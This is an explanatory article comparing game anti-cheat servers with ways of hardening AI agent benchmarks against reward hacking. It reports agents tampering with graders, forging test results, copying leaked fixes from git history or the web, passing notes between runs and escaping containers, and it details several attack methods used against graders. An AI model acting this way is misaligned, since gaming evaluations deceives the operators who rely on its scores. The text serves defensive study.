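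To study longer work, Thaman linked the steps into chains of up to seven, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one tested on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. That is plausible, but every family of tasks introduces the hidden test at the same step, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hidden test from that of chain length.

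### The hardened setting

The ordinary version of the benchmark was meant to resemble common practice, with grading scripts and useful metadata near the agent's files. In the hardened version, Thaman randomised intermediate results, verified each step, limited the files the agent could read and protected the grading. The grading protections included strict output formats, protected files and failing closed, meaning that a crash or malformed result counted as a failure.

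Together, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, averaged across all models and tasks. Agents still solved 82.8% of tasks, down from 83.2%, so the protection did little to hinder honest work. Protecting the grading had the largest effect of any single change, cutting exploits by 41.5%, followed by limiting file access, at 36.9%. These two changes are also the most like an authoritative server, which makes the decisions itself and withholds what the player should not see.

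The remaining 0.8% is probably an underestimate, because the program that detects exploits uses fixed rules and can miss new kinds of cheating. Thaman therefore treats all the reported rates as lower bounds. He also expects hardening to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits, unless developers keep improving the environments.

### BenchShield's seven dimensions

A list of a benchmark's flaws doesn't show whether a particular agent exploited them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks for both flaws and exploitation. In one example, two agents passed the same task, which was to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One analysed the records, while the other found the answers online. The environment was equally vulnerable in both runs, and both agents got the same score.

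BenchShield divides the integrity of a score into seven dimensions. The game equivalents in the table are not from the paper.

| Dimension | What must hold | Game equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected information | The server withholds an unseen enemy's position |
| Authority | The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader | The player cannot edit the server's records |
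| Handoff | Only the files the task asks for pass from the agent to the grader | The server accepts only permitted requests |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader | The server decides the match result |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass | A player cannot win by crashing the match |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files give no improper help in later attempts | Each match starts from a clean state |
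| Semantic adequacy | A pass means the agent did the intended task | The rules match what the designers intended |

Software can check the first six from records of what happened in the environment, but the last needs a judgement about what the task was for, as another example shows. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The grader ran separately, out of the agent's reach, and rebuilt the proof from the files the agent was allowed to submit. A setting in those files turned off part of Lean's own checking, and the grader followed it, so an invalid proof earned full marks.

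### When agents start to cheat

Zheng and colleagues studied real runs by collecting trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's actions and their results. Three annotators independently reviewed each trajectory and settled their disagreements. Of the 456 trajectories in the final collection, 314 (69%) contain reward hacking.

The 69% comes from a selected sample, so it isn't the rate at which agents normally cheat. The researchers chose the 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, kept only those with complete records, and included both spontaneous attacks and attacks that someone had deliberately elicited. Some of the 314 are failed attempts. Two of the three sources, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, supplied 31,482 runs. Only 73 of those runs are in the collection, and 62 of the 73 contain reward hacking. The 62 are 0.2% of the 31,482, but that isn't the normal rate either, because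 the annotators didn't label the other runs.

The collection is more useful for studying how cheating develops. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76%. The agents usually did legitimate work first, although the weaknesses they later exploited were there from the start and some agents began exploring them early. The elicited attacks may have shifted these figures, because an agent told to cheat has less reason to try the honest route first.

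Many of the attacks combined several weaknesses. Agents often began by accessing protected information or changing something that belonged to the grader, and only later affected the score. In the most common sequence, the agent took control of the grader's files or settings, and the score then came from an untrusted source. In the next most common, the agent took the same kind of control, and the grader then counted a failure as a pass. An operator could have stopped either sequence at the first step by keeping the grader's files where the agent could not write to them.

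## Keeping state and grading on the trusted side

How an operator keeps the grader out of the agent's reach depends on what the agent produces. If the task is to book a flight or play a game, the agent changes records that a server can hold and score, as a game server does. If the task is to write a program, the grader usually has to run that program, so the agent's code runs during grading even though the agent has stopped.

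### Environments that run as a service

OpenEnv is a framework for building agent environments, and its technical committee includes Meta-PyTorch, Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Each OpenEnv environment has a server program and a client program. The client calls "reset" to start an attempt and "step" to send each action. Each step returns an observation, a reward and a signal showing whether the attempt is over. The server can run in a container on the same computer as the client or at a remote address.

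Suppose the server simulates an airline's booking site, and the task is to book the cheapest morning flight to Oslo. The agent asks for a seat on a particular flight. The server checks that the seat is free, writes the reservation into its own database and returns a confirmation page. This is the same update cycle that a game server runs, with the agent in the player's place. When the attempt ends, the server looks up the reservation and calculates the reward.

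The word "client" is slightly misleading here. A game client runs on the player's machine, but OpenEnv's client is part of the operator's training program. That program passes on the model's action and gives the reward to the learning step, so only the action comes from the untrusted party. Separating the client and server into two programs doesn't itself create a trust boundary, because an agent that could run commands on the server's computer might still change the server's files.

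Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, describe an environment with two functions. The first, T, takes the current observation and the agent's action and gives the next observation. The second, R, takes the same pair and gives the reward:

next observation = T(observation, action)

reward = R(observation, action)

In a service, the server calculates both, and the agent supplies only the action. The agent can still cheat if R rewards an action by mistake, or if an observation reveals something the task was supposed to hide.

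### Collecting evidence from a service

Many tasks give the agent both its own sandbox and a service to work with. Harbor, a harness from the team behind Terminal-Bench, supports tasks in which the agent's container runs alongside others, such as a database the agent writes to or a server that logs the agent's requests (*Core Concepts*, Harbor documentation). These extra containers often hold the best evidence of what the agent did.

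If the task uses a separate grading container, Harbor first stops the agent's container. It then runs a command inside the database's container to save the database's contents to a file, copies the file to the grading container and runs the grader there. Because the agent's container has already stopped, a program the agent left running can't alter the database while Harbor copies it.

By Harbor's own account, the evidence is reliable only if the agent could not run its own code inside the service's container, and the task author must ensure this. Being able to send requests to a database doesn't by itself let the agent edit the database's files, but a badly written service can make that possible. Harbor can also save evidence from the agent's own container, but its guidance is to trust that evidence no more than anything else the agent submits.

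Multi-step tasks have a further weakness because the agent's container has to keep running between steps. Harbor can stop the container before collecting evidence only at the last step. At earlier steps, a leftover process can still send requests to the service. Prime Intellect's training library doesn't have this problem because it accepts Harbor tasks only if they have a single step.

### Faults that remain on the server

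WebArena has 812 web navigation tasks, and its grader examines page contents and uses an AI judge. Wang and colleagues' exploit for it relied on leaked answers and a grader that matched text too loosely. An agent could use both without altering a website's records, so moving those records to a better-protected machine would not have helped.

These faults could be repaired. After at most three rounds of patches, BenchJack could no longer cheat on WebArena or on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Wang and colleagues say that whether a benchmark stayed secure after patching depended on its original design. Those that did tended to have strong isolation, fixed scoring rules and a strict format for the agent's output.

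Roth and colleagues tested what agents do when a service has a leak or a faulty rule. They used TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and put a layer of software between the model and each game. Every action passed through this layer, which also gave the model a simulated file system. They planted four weaknesses there and automatically recorded when a model used one.

| Planted weakness | Games | Runs in which models used it |
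| --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden file contains the solution | 13 | 12.7% |
| The game's source code is visible and has a bug in its rules | 5 | 34.8% |
| A hidden file contains the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% |
| The game adds text from an editable file to what the opponent reads | 8 | 3.8% |

The percentages are averages over 12 models, and each run consisted of up to three games in a row. All 12 models exploited the rule bugs, from 8% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but used a rule bug in 28% of runs. Each model's figure for rule bugs comes from about 25 runs, five for each of five games, so small differences between models mean little.

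Because the researchers added the weaknesses and left the faulty code visible, the rates don't measure how often ordinary environments have such faults. But the server had complete control of the game and still awarded unearned wins because its own rules allowed them, which was also the problem with Pritchard's farm.

### When the grader has to run the agent's code

A game server never runs a player's code, but the grader of a coding task usually has to run the agent's code. Running the tests on a new machine isn't enough if the agent's code also runs there and can change the test report.

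SplitBench, the system by Houlamy and colleagues, deals with this by dividing grading into two jobs. A container runs the agent's code on the test inputs, and SplitBench assumes that the agent's code controls everything in that container. A separate program, called the Oracle, holds the expected answers and decides whether the agent passed. The container sends values, such as a number or a piece of text, to the Oracle. The Oracle doesn't accept a report that a test has passed, except in some tests of features that existed before the agent started.

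The server in Lehtonen's strategy game had nothing to check a reported win against. The Oracle has the right answers before the agent's code runs, so it can check reported results against them.

### Following one test through SplitBench

In the scripting-language task from DeepSWE, for example, the agent has to change the interpreter for a language called ABS so that "abcdef"[::2] yields "ace". The interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, is written in Go.

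**Capturing the changed files.** The agent edits the interpreter's source code and can test it any number of times. After the agent's environment stops, SplitBench compares the files in the interpreter's directory with the originals and lists each changed file with a fingerprint of its contents. It ignores Go test files and the compiled files the agent made. The task also limits the number and total size of the changed files.

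SplitBench passes only the directories that count as the agent's work to the tests. It leaves behind everything else, including running programs and any tools the agent replaced elsewhere on the system. In one known attack on Terminal-Bench, the agent replaces a download program that the test setup later calls, and the fake program installs a test runner that always reports success. Under SplitBench, the fake program never reaches the tests because it is outside those directories.

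Even reading an attacker's files is risky, so SplitBench reads them in a container that has no network access and runs nothing from the agent's workspace. SplitBench then checks what the container returns and makes the final list of files itself.

SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original environment, builds the modified interpreter once, and saves the result as a snapshot. Each group of tests starts from its own copy of that snapshot.

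DeepSWE's original test file lists each input next to its expected answer, in the same place as the agent's code. In the converted version, the Oracle sends the test container only the inputs and keeps the expected answers. For example, it sends the expression "abcdef"[::2] but not the answer, "ace". Other inputs include "abcdef"[::-1], which should give "fedcba", and "abcdef"[::0], which should give an error because a step can't be zero. The task has 109 inputs, which SplitBench sends in four groups.

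The agent's code can read these inputs when they arrive, but it can't pass them on. The agent has already stopped, the test container has no network connection, and SplitBench destroys the container when the group of tests ends.

**Returning bounded values.** A small program called an adapter gives each expression to the modified interpreter and reports the type and value of the result. The adapter has no information about which results are correct. For the first expression, a correct interpreter returns the string "ace".

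The agent's code could take over the adapter, so SplitBench restricts what the adapter can send. SplitBench accepts a single message in a strict format, with a maximum size, a fixed set of fields and a limit on each field. It also tracks which container sent the message. If the test group were taken from the message itself, a compromised adapter could present one group's results as another's.

The Oracle runs in its own process outside the container and compares each type and value with the hidden data. An attempt passes only if every check in every group succeeds.

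Suppose the agent has not added the feature, but its code has taken over the test container. If the code sends a message that all tests passed, the message doesn't fit the format, and the group fails. If it sends "abc" for the first expression, the value is wrong. If it sends "ace", that answer is right, but it also needs the answers to the other expressions, which it first sees during grading. Calculating them all correctly comes close to doing the task. SplitBench has no defence against an agent that remembers the answers, which is possible because DeepSWE's tests are public.

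Some tasks don't require the grader to run anything. In a chess task from Terminal-Bench, the agent is given a picture of a board and has to write the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with the correct ones. If a task's original tests use random inputs, the Oracle generates them from a number the operator keeps secret, so even an agent with access to the Oracle's code can't predict them.

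### Fresh containers and failing closed

One Terminal-Bench task shows why each group of tests needs its own container. The agent has to write a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python version first and then the compiled C version in the same container. Houlamy and colleagues found that the Python version could replace the compiled C program with one that printed the expected answer, so a file whose C version printed nothing could pass. With separate containers, the Python version cannot reach the C program.

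SplitBench also fails closed. If the adapter crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns a malformed message, that group of tests fails, as it would for a wrong answer. The agent's code controls everything in the test container, so errors there count against the agent. When the operator's systems fail, for example because the container software breaks, SplitBench marks the attempt as invalid and gives no result, so the attempt never counts as a pass.

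The Oracle needs protection too, because it reads values that an attacker may have chosen. In one early conversion, a number from the test container set how much memory the Oracle reserved, so a huge number could have exhausted the memory of the operator's computer. A reviewing agent found the flaw. Every Oracle now runs under time and memory limits, and if it crashes or hangs while judging a group, the group fails.

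### Converting 180 tasks

A new grading system is more useful if it works with existing benchmarks. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. They succeeded with 180, made up of 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

For each conversion, one AI agent rewrote the task's grading without changing what the tests required, and a second agent, the reviewer, looked for ways to break the result. They repeated this until the reviewer was satisfied, usually after two rounds. The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67.

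The median cost was about $10 a task at public prices, and the median time was just under two hours. The total was about $3,000, an average of roughly $17 a task, so some conversions must have cost much more than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work, later rework when the conversion rules changed, and the researchers' time, some of which went into writing and revising those rules.

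Before accepting a conversion, the researchers ran four kinds of work through both the new grader and the original:

- the benchmark's own solution, which had to pass both
- an attempt that changed nothing, which had to fail both
- plausible but wrong solutions, on which the two graders had to agree
- attacks that tampered with the grading, which had to fail SplitBench

The last group contained 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. One task was to fix a security flaw in a file, and the original grader accepted an attack that deleted the file.

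The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conversion was accepted only once it rejected the attacks, and the agents had to repair any that didn't. The 230 is more informative because nobody adjusted the original graders. But the converting agents wrote the attacks for this purpose, so 54% isn't a typical attacker's success rate.

### Agreement with the original graders

A grader that failed every attempt would be secure but useless, so the researchers checked that the conversions still graded honest work correctly. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks under both systems, twice each, then regraded the files from every attempt with the other system.

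The two systems agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. Of the 18 disagreements, 12 arose because the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader used whatever test files the agent left, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own. In another five, all on one DeepSWE task, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted the crashes as passes, an error that failing closed prevents. The last involved a program that gave different results each time it ran.

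The 98.7% figure excludes five tasks whose tests depended on something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server. It also excludes seven cases in which SplitBench rejected the agent's files because they contained symbolic links (shortcuts to other files), which two of the conversions should have allowed. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%.

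Agents also had about the same success under both systems. Over the two rounds, Sonnet passed 241 of 360 attempts with the original graders and 243 with SplitBench. GPT passed 284 of 358 with the original graders and 274 with SplitBench. SplitBench turns off the model provider's web search and discards software installed outside the task's files. These restrictions may explain some of GPT's small drop. The time agents took hardly changed.

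### Attackers who know the grading code

In the most demanding test, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 as an attacker and told it to get a pass without solving the task. It attempted each task twice, once with limited knowledge and once with full knowledge. With limited knowledge, it had a description of SplitBench's design. With full knowledge, it also had the adapter and the Oracle's code for that task, but not the hidden data.

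| Result | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own safeguards stopped the attempt | 41 | 12 |
| SplitBench rejected the work | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
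| Total | 180 | 180 |

When attackers had full knowledge, SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 completed attempts, or 75%. When they had limited knowledge, it rejected 117 of 139, or 84%. SplitBench doesn't depend on keeping the grading code secret, but seeing the code helped attackers find weak tests.

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (short pieces of text) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million. SplitBench kept the original test, including this flaw. The original graders accepted 40 of the same 47 attempts and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

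The 47 passes came from 34 tasks. The attacker found weak tests in 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (43%), but in only 5 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks (4%).

The three faked implementations show a limit of comparing values. In one task, the agent had to add statistics over a moving range of data to a software library. The attacker's code passed the calculations to pandas, another library that already does them. In another task, the library was supposed to reject text containing line breaks. The attacker left the library unchanged and replaced part of the adapter with code that reported a rejection when it found a line break.

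In the third attack, the attacker's code stopped the tests from running and wrote the results itself. The expected results, such as an error or a blocked call, could be worked out from the task and the grading code. Hiding the expected answers gives little protection when they are easy to guess. The original graders rejected all three attempts, but only because the attacks targeted SplitBench's adapter. Houlamy and colleagues argue that an attack written for the original graders would have been easier.

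One conversion didn't test the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, a chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code gave the right answer, and the attacker read it. These were simple mistakes, but the reviewing agent had approved both conversions. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, converted, reviewed and attacked the tasks, so all three stages may have missed the same kinds of mistake. The researchers recommend that a person review each conversion if the operator doesn't run a similar set of attacks.

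They also tried the attacker on the original graders, but the model's safeguards interfered with 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when given the same files, so this comparison is direct. The unfinished attempts make the 71 hard to compare with the results in the table.

### What SplitBench can't grade

SplitBench excludes 14 Terminal-Bench tasks by design. Five need special privileges or changes to system directories, and two leave their product where SplitBench can't capture it. In three, the product is a running program, which is lost because SplitBench copies only files. The remaining four require the agent's code to reach a certain speed, but SplitBench grades only the code's output because the code controls the container it runs in. SplitBench excludes another eight tasks for practical reasons. For example,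 four were too large, and in two the benchmark's own solution failed its own tests.

Tasks that ask the agent to build and run a server therefore don't fully fit either design in this section. The operator can't keep the server on the trusted side, because the agent is building it, and copying its files into a fresh container would lose its running state. Desktop and browser tasks can have the same problem when the result is the state of a running system.

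SplitBench also makes an exception to its main rule in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions. These tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that the agent has not broken existing features. Converting them all would have taken a lot of work, so SplitBench accepts the test runner's report of which ones passed. The agent's code can forge that report. The code must still return the right values for the new feature, so forging the report isn't enough to pass the task, but it could hide damage to the rest of the program.

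The design also assumes that code cannot escape its container. SplitBench uses Docker, whose containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain full control of the host. An agent that escaped SplitBench's test container in a similar way could reach the Oracle and its hidden answers. The researchers told their attacker not to try this, so the results do not cover such escapes. They suggest that operators could replace Docker with small virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

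### How other frameworks divide the work

Most frameworks protect some part of the grading. The table, based on descriptions by Houlamy and colleagues, compares where the agent's code runs during grading and where the pass-or-fail decision comes from.

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the decision comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox the agent worked in | A program outside the sandbox, using results from inside it |
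| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's patch | The test log from that container |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | The same container, under a different user account |
| Harbor, shared | The agent's container | The same container |
| Harbor, separate | A fresh grading container | The same grading container |
| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | The grading container, under a restricted account | The same container, under a different account |
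| MirrorCode | Its own containers | A comparison outside them |
| SplitBench | A fresh container for each group of tests | The Oracle, outside them |

A trusted grader that runs outside the sandbox can still rely on untrusted measurements. In Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, the scoring program runs on the operator's computer. But if it needs to run the agent's code, it usually does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, with all the files and tools the agent left there.

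By default, Harbor grades in the agent's container. In May, Harbor (2026) added the option of grading in a separate container. The task's author lists the files to copy across, such as a single answer file, and the grader receives only those files from the agent's container. The author can also give the grader different software or more memory. Like SplitBench, this arrangement can't preserve running programs.

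A separate container is a strong defence for a task that ends in an answer file, because the grader only has to read the file. It is weaker for code, which the grader has to run. In the ABS task, Harbor's separate container would hold the modified interpreter alongside the test program and the expected result, "ace". DeepSWE already applies the agent's patch inside a separate container, so any extra files in the patch are present when the tests run.

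In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker to deal with this. Rewardkit, Harbor's package for writing graders, normally runs its checks in the container and saves the score to a file there. With the Worker, a grader can run the agent's program under a restricted user account in the grading container. In the ABS task, the interpreter would then run under an account that can't open the file containing "ace".

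This is an improvement, but the answer is still in the same container as the agent's code, and only file permissions keep them apart. A mistake in the permissions or a flaw in the operating system could expose it. The author of each task also has to choose to use the Worker and decide which results to trust. If the grader accepts the program's own success signal, the agent's code could still forge it. All the tests for a task also share one container, so one test may be able to affect another.

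MirrorCode comes closest to SplitBench. Its agents rebuild a program by studying how the original behaves, and its grader compares the two programs' outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. It needs only one kind of comparison because all its tasks have the same form. SplitBench needs a separate Oracle for each task, and the one for the ABS task is 259 lines of code, plus about 300 for the adapter.

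Terminal-Bench has changed since the version that SplitBench converted. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the grader in separate containers and collects the agent's files at the end of the attempt. Version 4.0 removed 8 tasks and fixed 19 others, some by correcting their graders. In November 2026, its developers also began to adopt the Worker. The high rate of successful attacks on the original graders was therefore measured on an older version, and Houlamy and colleagues have not published the same test on the newer ones.

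## Keeping hidden information out of reach

A server can decide every outcome in a game and still send hidden information to players' clients. Wallhacks show opponents behind walls by using position data the server has already sent.

*BlackMirror* (Park, Ahmad and Lee) attributes wallhacks solely to the client holding more of the game state than it needs to draw the scene. A cheat can read the extra state from the client's memory, on its way to the graphics card, or on the card itself. The obvious remedy is for the server not to send the extra state.

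### Sending only what a player could see

In Riot Games' *League of Legends*, the server withholds an enemy's position until the client needs to display it. When Riot was developing the shooter *Valorant*, a producer asked Chamberlain, the game's anti-cheat lead, why *League* had no problem with wallhacks. Chamberlain then built a similar system, called Fog of War, for *Valorant*.

In the first prototype, the server checked a straight line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent. If something blocked the line, the server stopped sending that opponent's position. This failed at corners and doorways, where a player might see an opponent's shoulder but not the centre of the body, so honest players saw opponents appear from nowhere. Chamberlain tried ten lines per check, but these still missed some visible opponents. A ten-player match also needed more than 350 checks per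 update, or over 3,500 lines, on a server meant to update 128 times a second.

Network delay makes opponents appear late too. Suppose an opponent runs towards a corner at 6 metres a second, and the server's message takes 100 milliseconds to arrive. The opponent covers 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 metres in that time. If the server waits to send the opponent's position until the opponent reaches the corner, the other player doesn't see the opponent until they are 0.6 metres into the open.

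The server therefore has to send the position early. Chamberlain enlarged the box that the server tests around each character by the character's velocity times a look-ahead time longer than the expected delay. With a look-ahead of 150 milliseconds, the box in this example extends 0.9 metres ahead of the runner. A wallhack can then show the opponent for the last 0.9 metres before the corner, and if the opponent turns back, the cheater still knows someone was there.

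The final version replaced the lines with a table. Riot divides each map into small cells and works out in advance which cells are visible from which others, so the server only has to look up two cells. If any part of one cell is visible from any part of the other, the server sends the opponent's position, so its mistakes tend to reveal a hidden opponent and rarely conceal a visible one. The system's share of the server's processing time fell from 50% in the first prototype to under 2%.

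A server that withholds information must also bring the client up to date later. In one bug, an opponent began defusing a bomb while out of sight. A player who then came round the corner saw the opponent standing normally, because the server had never sent the message that the defusing had started. Riot's engineers built a general system to restart such effects at the right point.

Chamberlain wrote wallhacks to test Fog of War, and had the server record how long each character's position was available to opponents. The time was unusually long for a character called Jett. One of her abilities had left an inaudible sound playing in an endless loop, which made the server keep sending her position. Ordinary play would probably not have exposed this leak.

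Chamberlain says that Fog of War drastically reduces the time for which enemy positions are available, but gives no figure for the reduction.

### A visibility test on the player's machine

Park and colleagues argue that filtering on the server will always reveal too much, because the server's information about each player is slightly out of date. Their system, BlackMirror, sends opponents' positions to the player's machine but keeps them in an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. SGX, a feature of some Intel processors, provides the enclave.

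The server encrypts its updates so that only the enclave can read them. For each frame, the enclave estimates where everyone is now and works out which parts of the view the walls block. It releases an opponent's position to the rest of the game only if some part of that opponent should be visible.

A cheater could feed the enclave false key presses so that it calculates the view from beyond a wall. To prevent this, the enclave attaches a code to the inputs it used, and the server checks that it received the same inputs. The cheater then has to send the false inputs to the server too, which moves the character into the open, where opponents can see it.

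Park and colleagues tested BlackMirror on *Quake II* and reported that its visibility test was 97.3% to 98.6% accurate, depending on the settings. That figure counts all opponents, including those in plain view. Based on the published counts, the enclave revealed about 1.9% to 3.5% of the opponents it should have hidden. It wrongly hid a visible one in fewer than 0.04% of cases. The protection added 0.57 milliseconds to each frame, of the roughly 16 milliseconds available at 60 frames a second.

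BlackMirror does not stop programs that aim on the player's behalf, since these need only visible opponents. It also does not hide someone partly covered by a bush, and the study excludes attacks on SGX itself.

Hiding information is harder in games without a central server, because every machine normally holds the whole game state, as in *Age of Empires*. *OpenConflict* (Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues) presents protocols for strategy games that give each client only the data it may see. A client queries its opponents for which of their units are in its field of view, without revealing where it is looking. Park and colleagues expect this to be too slow for 3D games, where a player can see much further and many more objects block the view.

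### Answers within the agent's reach

If the answer the operator meant to hide is in a file or on a website that the agent can open, the agent can read it with its ordinary tools, without a special program.

SWE-bench tests agents on real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The agent's copy of the project includes its git history, the record of changes to the code. In older versions of the benchmark's containers, this history ran past the starting point of the task and included the fix, so the agent could read it.

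The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had found roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the repositories' commit history. aicybr's review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, reports that the developers later repeated the test with the leak closed and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 percentage points, but the score fell by only 5.2. If both accounts are right, the model could have fixed most of those bugs without copying. The drop in score after an operator closes a leak can therefore greatly understate how often the agent used the leak.

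The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found several leaks in its own tests. One was in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the agent must find secret text called a flag. Someone had accidentally left a flag in a task's configuration file, and agents found it. Other agents found flags or solutions in online write-ups of the competitions. GPT-5 did this in three cases and o3 in one.

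CAISI had also allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the project that already contained the bug fix. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the git history, but CAISI found no case where it viewed the fix for its own task.

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up a fix that won't be written until next month. CAISI distinguishes this from training contamination, in which the model learned the answers before the test.

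Newer models have looked up answers much more often. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model found the fix online in 57% of the attempts and in the git history in 9%.

Even a hint that a solution exists can prompt an agent to search for it. One task used a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on its machine, but that copy included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

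The customer-records task in Terminal-Bench 3 shows why a well-protected grader is not enough. The agent that found the answers online got them from the task's public source files, and its work passed all ten tests. Zheng and colleagues point out that the grader ran separately and worked as designed, but it received only the finished file, which contained no record of how the agent had produced it.

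### Closing the routes to the answer

SplitBench, whose Oracle keeps the answers away from the agent's code, sorts everything in a task into three classes. In the scripting-language task, they look like this:

| Class | Example | Where it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | The instructions and the language's source code | The agent's environment |
| Evaluation inputs | The adapter that runs the language | The test container, after the agent has stopped |
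| Hidden | The expected value "ace" | Nowhere outside the trusted side |

A game server has to reveal an opponent slightly early because play continues while the message travels. A grader needs no such margin because it can wait until the agent has stopped before releasing any test inputs.

Sorting a task's files doesn't stop an agent from finding copies elsewhere. Jain describes a stricter version of Cursor's harness that deletes the git history before the agent starts and blocks internet access except to approved sites for installing software. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score fell under the stricter harness.

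| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 7.5 | 20.7 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the drop for Composer, its own model. The figures are only a rough measure of copying, because blocking the internet may also hinder honest work, and the approved sites may offer newer versions of a project with the bug already fixed. Jain also found that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

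Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a stricter network rule, under which the agent has no network access and the necessary software is installed in advance. Its rule for the history is milder. Epoch AI removes only the history after the bug report, so the agent can still read how the code developed up to that point, as a real programmer would. The SWE-bench team has since removed the later history from its own containers.

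Zheng and colleagues came to a different view of which defence matters most. For each defence, they worked out which attacks in their collection it would have prevented on its own. Hiding the grader's files until grading would have stopped most of the leaks that a fully separate grader would have stopped. Blocking the internet would have removed only 2% of the exposure.

The two results probably differ because the answers were in different places. Most of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues collected used files already in the environment, while Cursor tested agents on famous public bugs whose fixes anyone can look up. An operator has to find out where a benchmark's answers are before choosing a defence.

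An agent limited to an approved list of sites may still find a published solution on one of them. SplitBench's network filter can't prevent this because it can see which site the agent contacts but not what the agent requests. Houlamy and colleagues suggest checking individual requests instead, but the filter would then have to decrypt the agent's traffic. Agents can also use a permitted service to pass messages from one run to another. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, agents left each other notes through a software store they were allowed to use.

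### Test inputs that an agent cannot memorise

Anyone can read the 109 test inputs for the scripting-language task online, with their expected answers. An agent that remembers them could add a special case for each one and pass SplitBench. But if "abcdef"[::3] was not one of those inputs, the language would fail to return the correct answer, "ad".

Now suppose the grader generates a new expression for each test from six random lower-case letters and a step from 1 to 5. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, possible strings and five possible steps for each, which makes about 1.5 billion possible expressions. The chance that a given test matches one of the 109 remembered inputs is at most about one in 14 million, so the agent's code has to compute the answers to pass a dozen such tests.

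A secret seed, such as the number SplitBench's Oracle uses to generate random inputs, makes this practical. The agent can't predict the tests, but the operator can use the seed to regenerate them exactly and check a disputed result. The operator also needs a trusted solution to calculate the right answers, because nobody has written them down in advance.

SplitBench does not do this for the scripting-language task. It keeps the task's 109 fixed inputs because its conversions are meant to leave each benchmark's tests unchanged.

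Fresh inputs also have limits. They would not have stopped the attacker who passed the calculations to an existing library, since that library gives correct answers for any input. Many tasks also have no inputs to vary. A bug in a particular project, for example, may have only one sensible fix. The operator of a hacking challenge could make a published flag useless by changing the flag before every run, but an agent could still follow a published walkthrough to find the new one.

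### Secrets that do not expire

An opponent's position in *Valorant* is useful for only a few seconds, so Riot only has to hide it for a short time. A benchmark's answers stay useful for as long as people use the benchmark, and the operator cannot take them back once they are public. One of the agents in Cursor's study found a copy of SWE-bench on another website, including the hidden tests and correct fixes.

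Blocking every website would not remove what a model learned in training. In the attacks on SplitBench, 12 of the 64 false passes relied only on public answers, which the attacker had remembered or found online. Houlamy and colleagues say that their system cannot prevent such passes, and that a benchmark needing protection against them must keep its test inputs unpublished.

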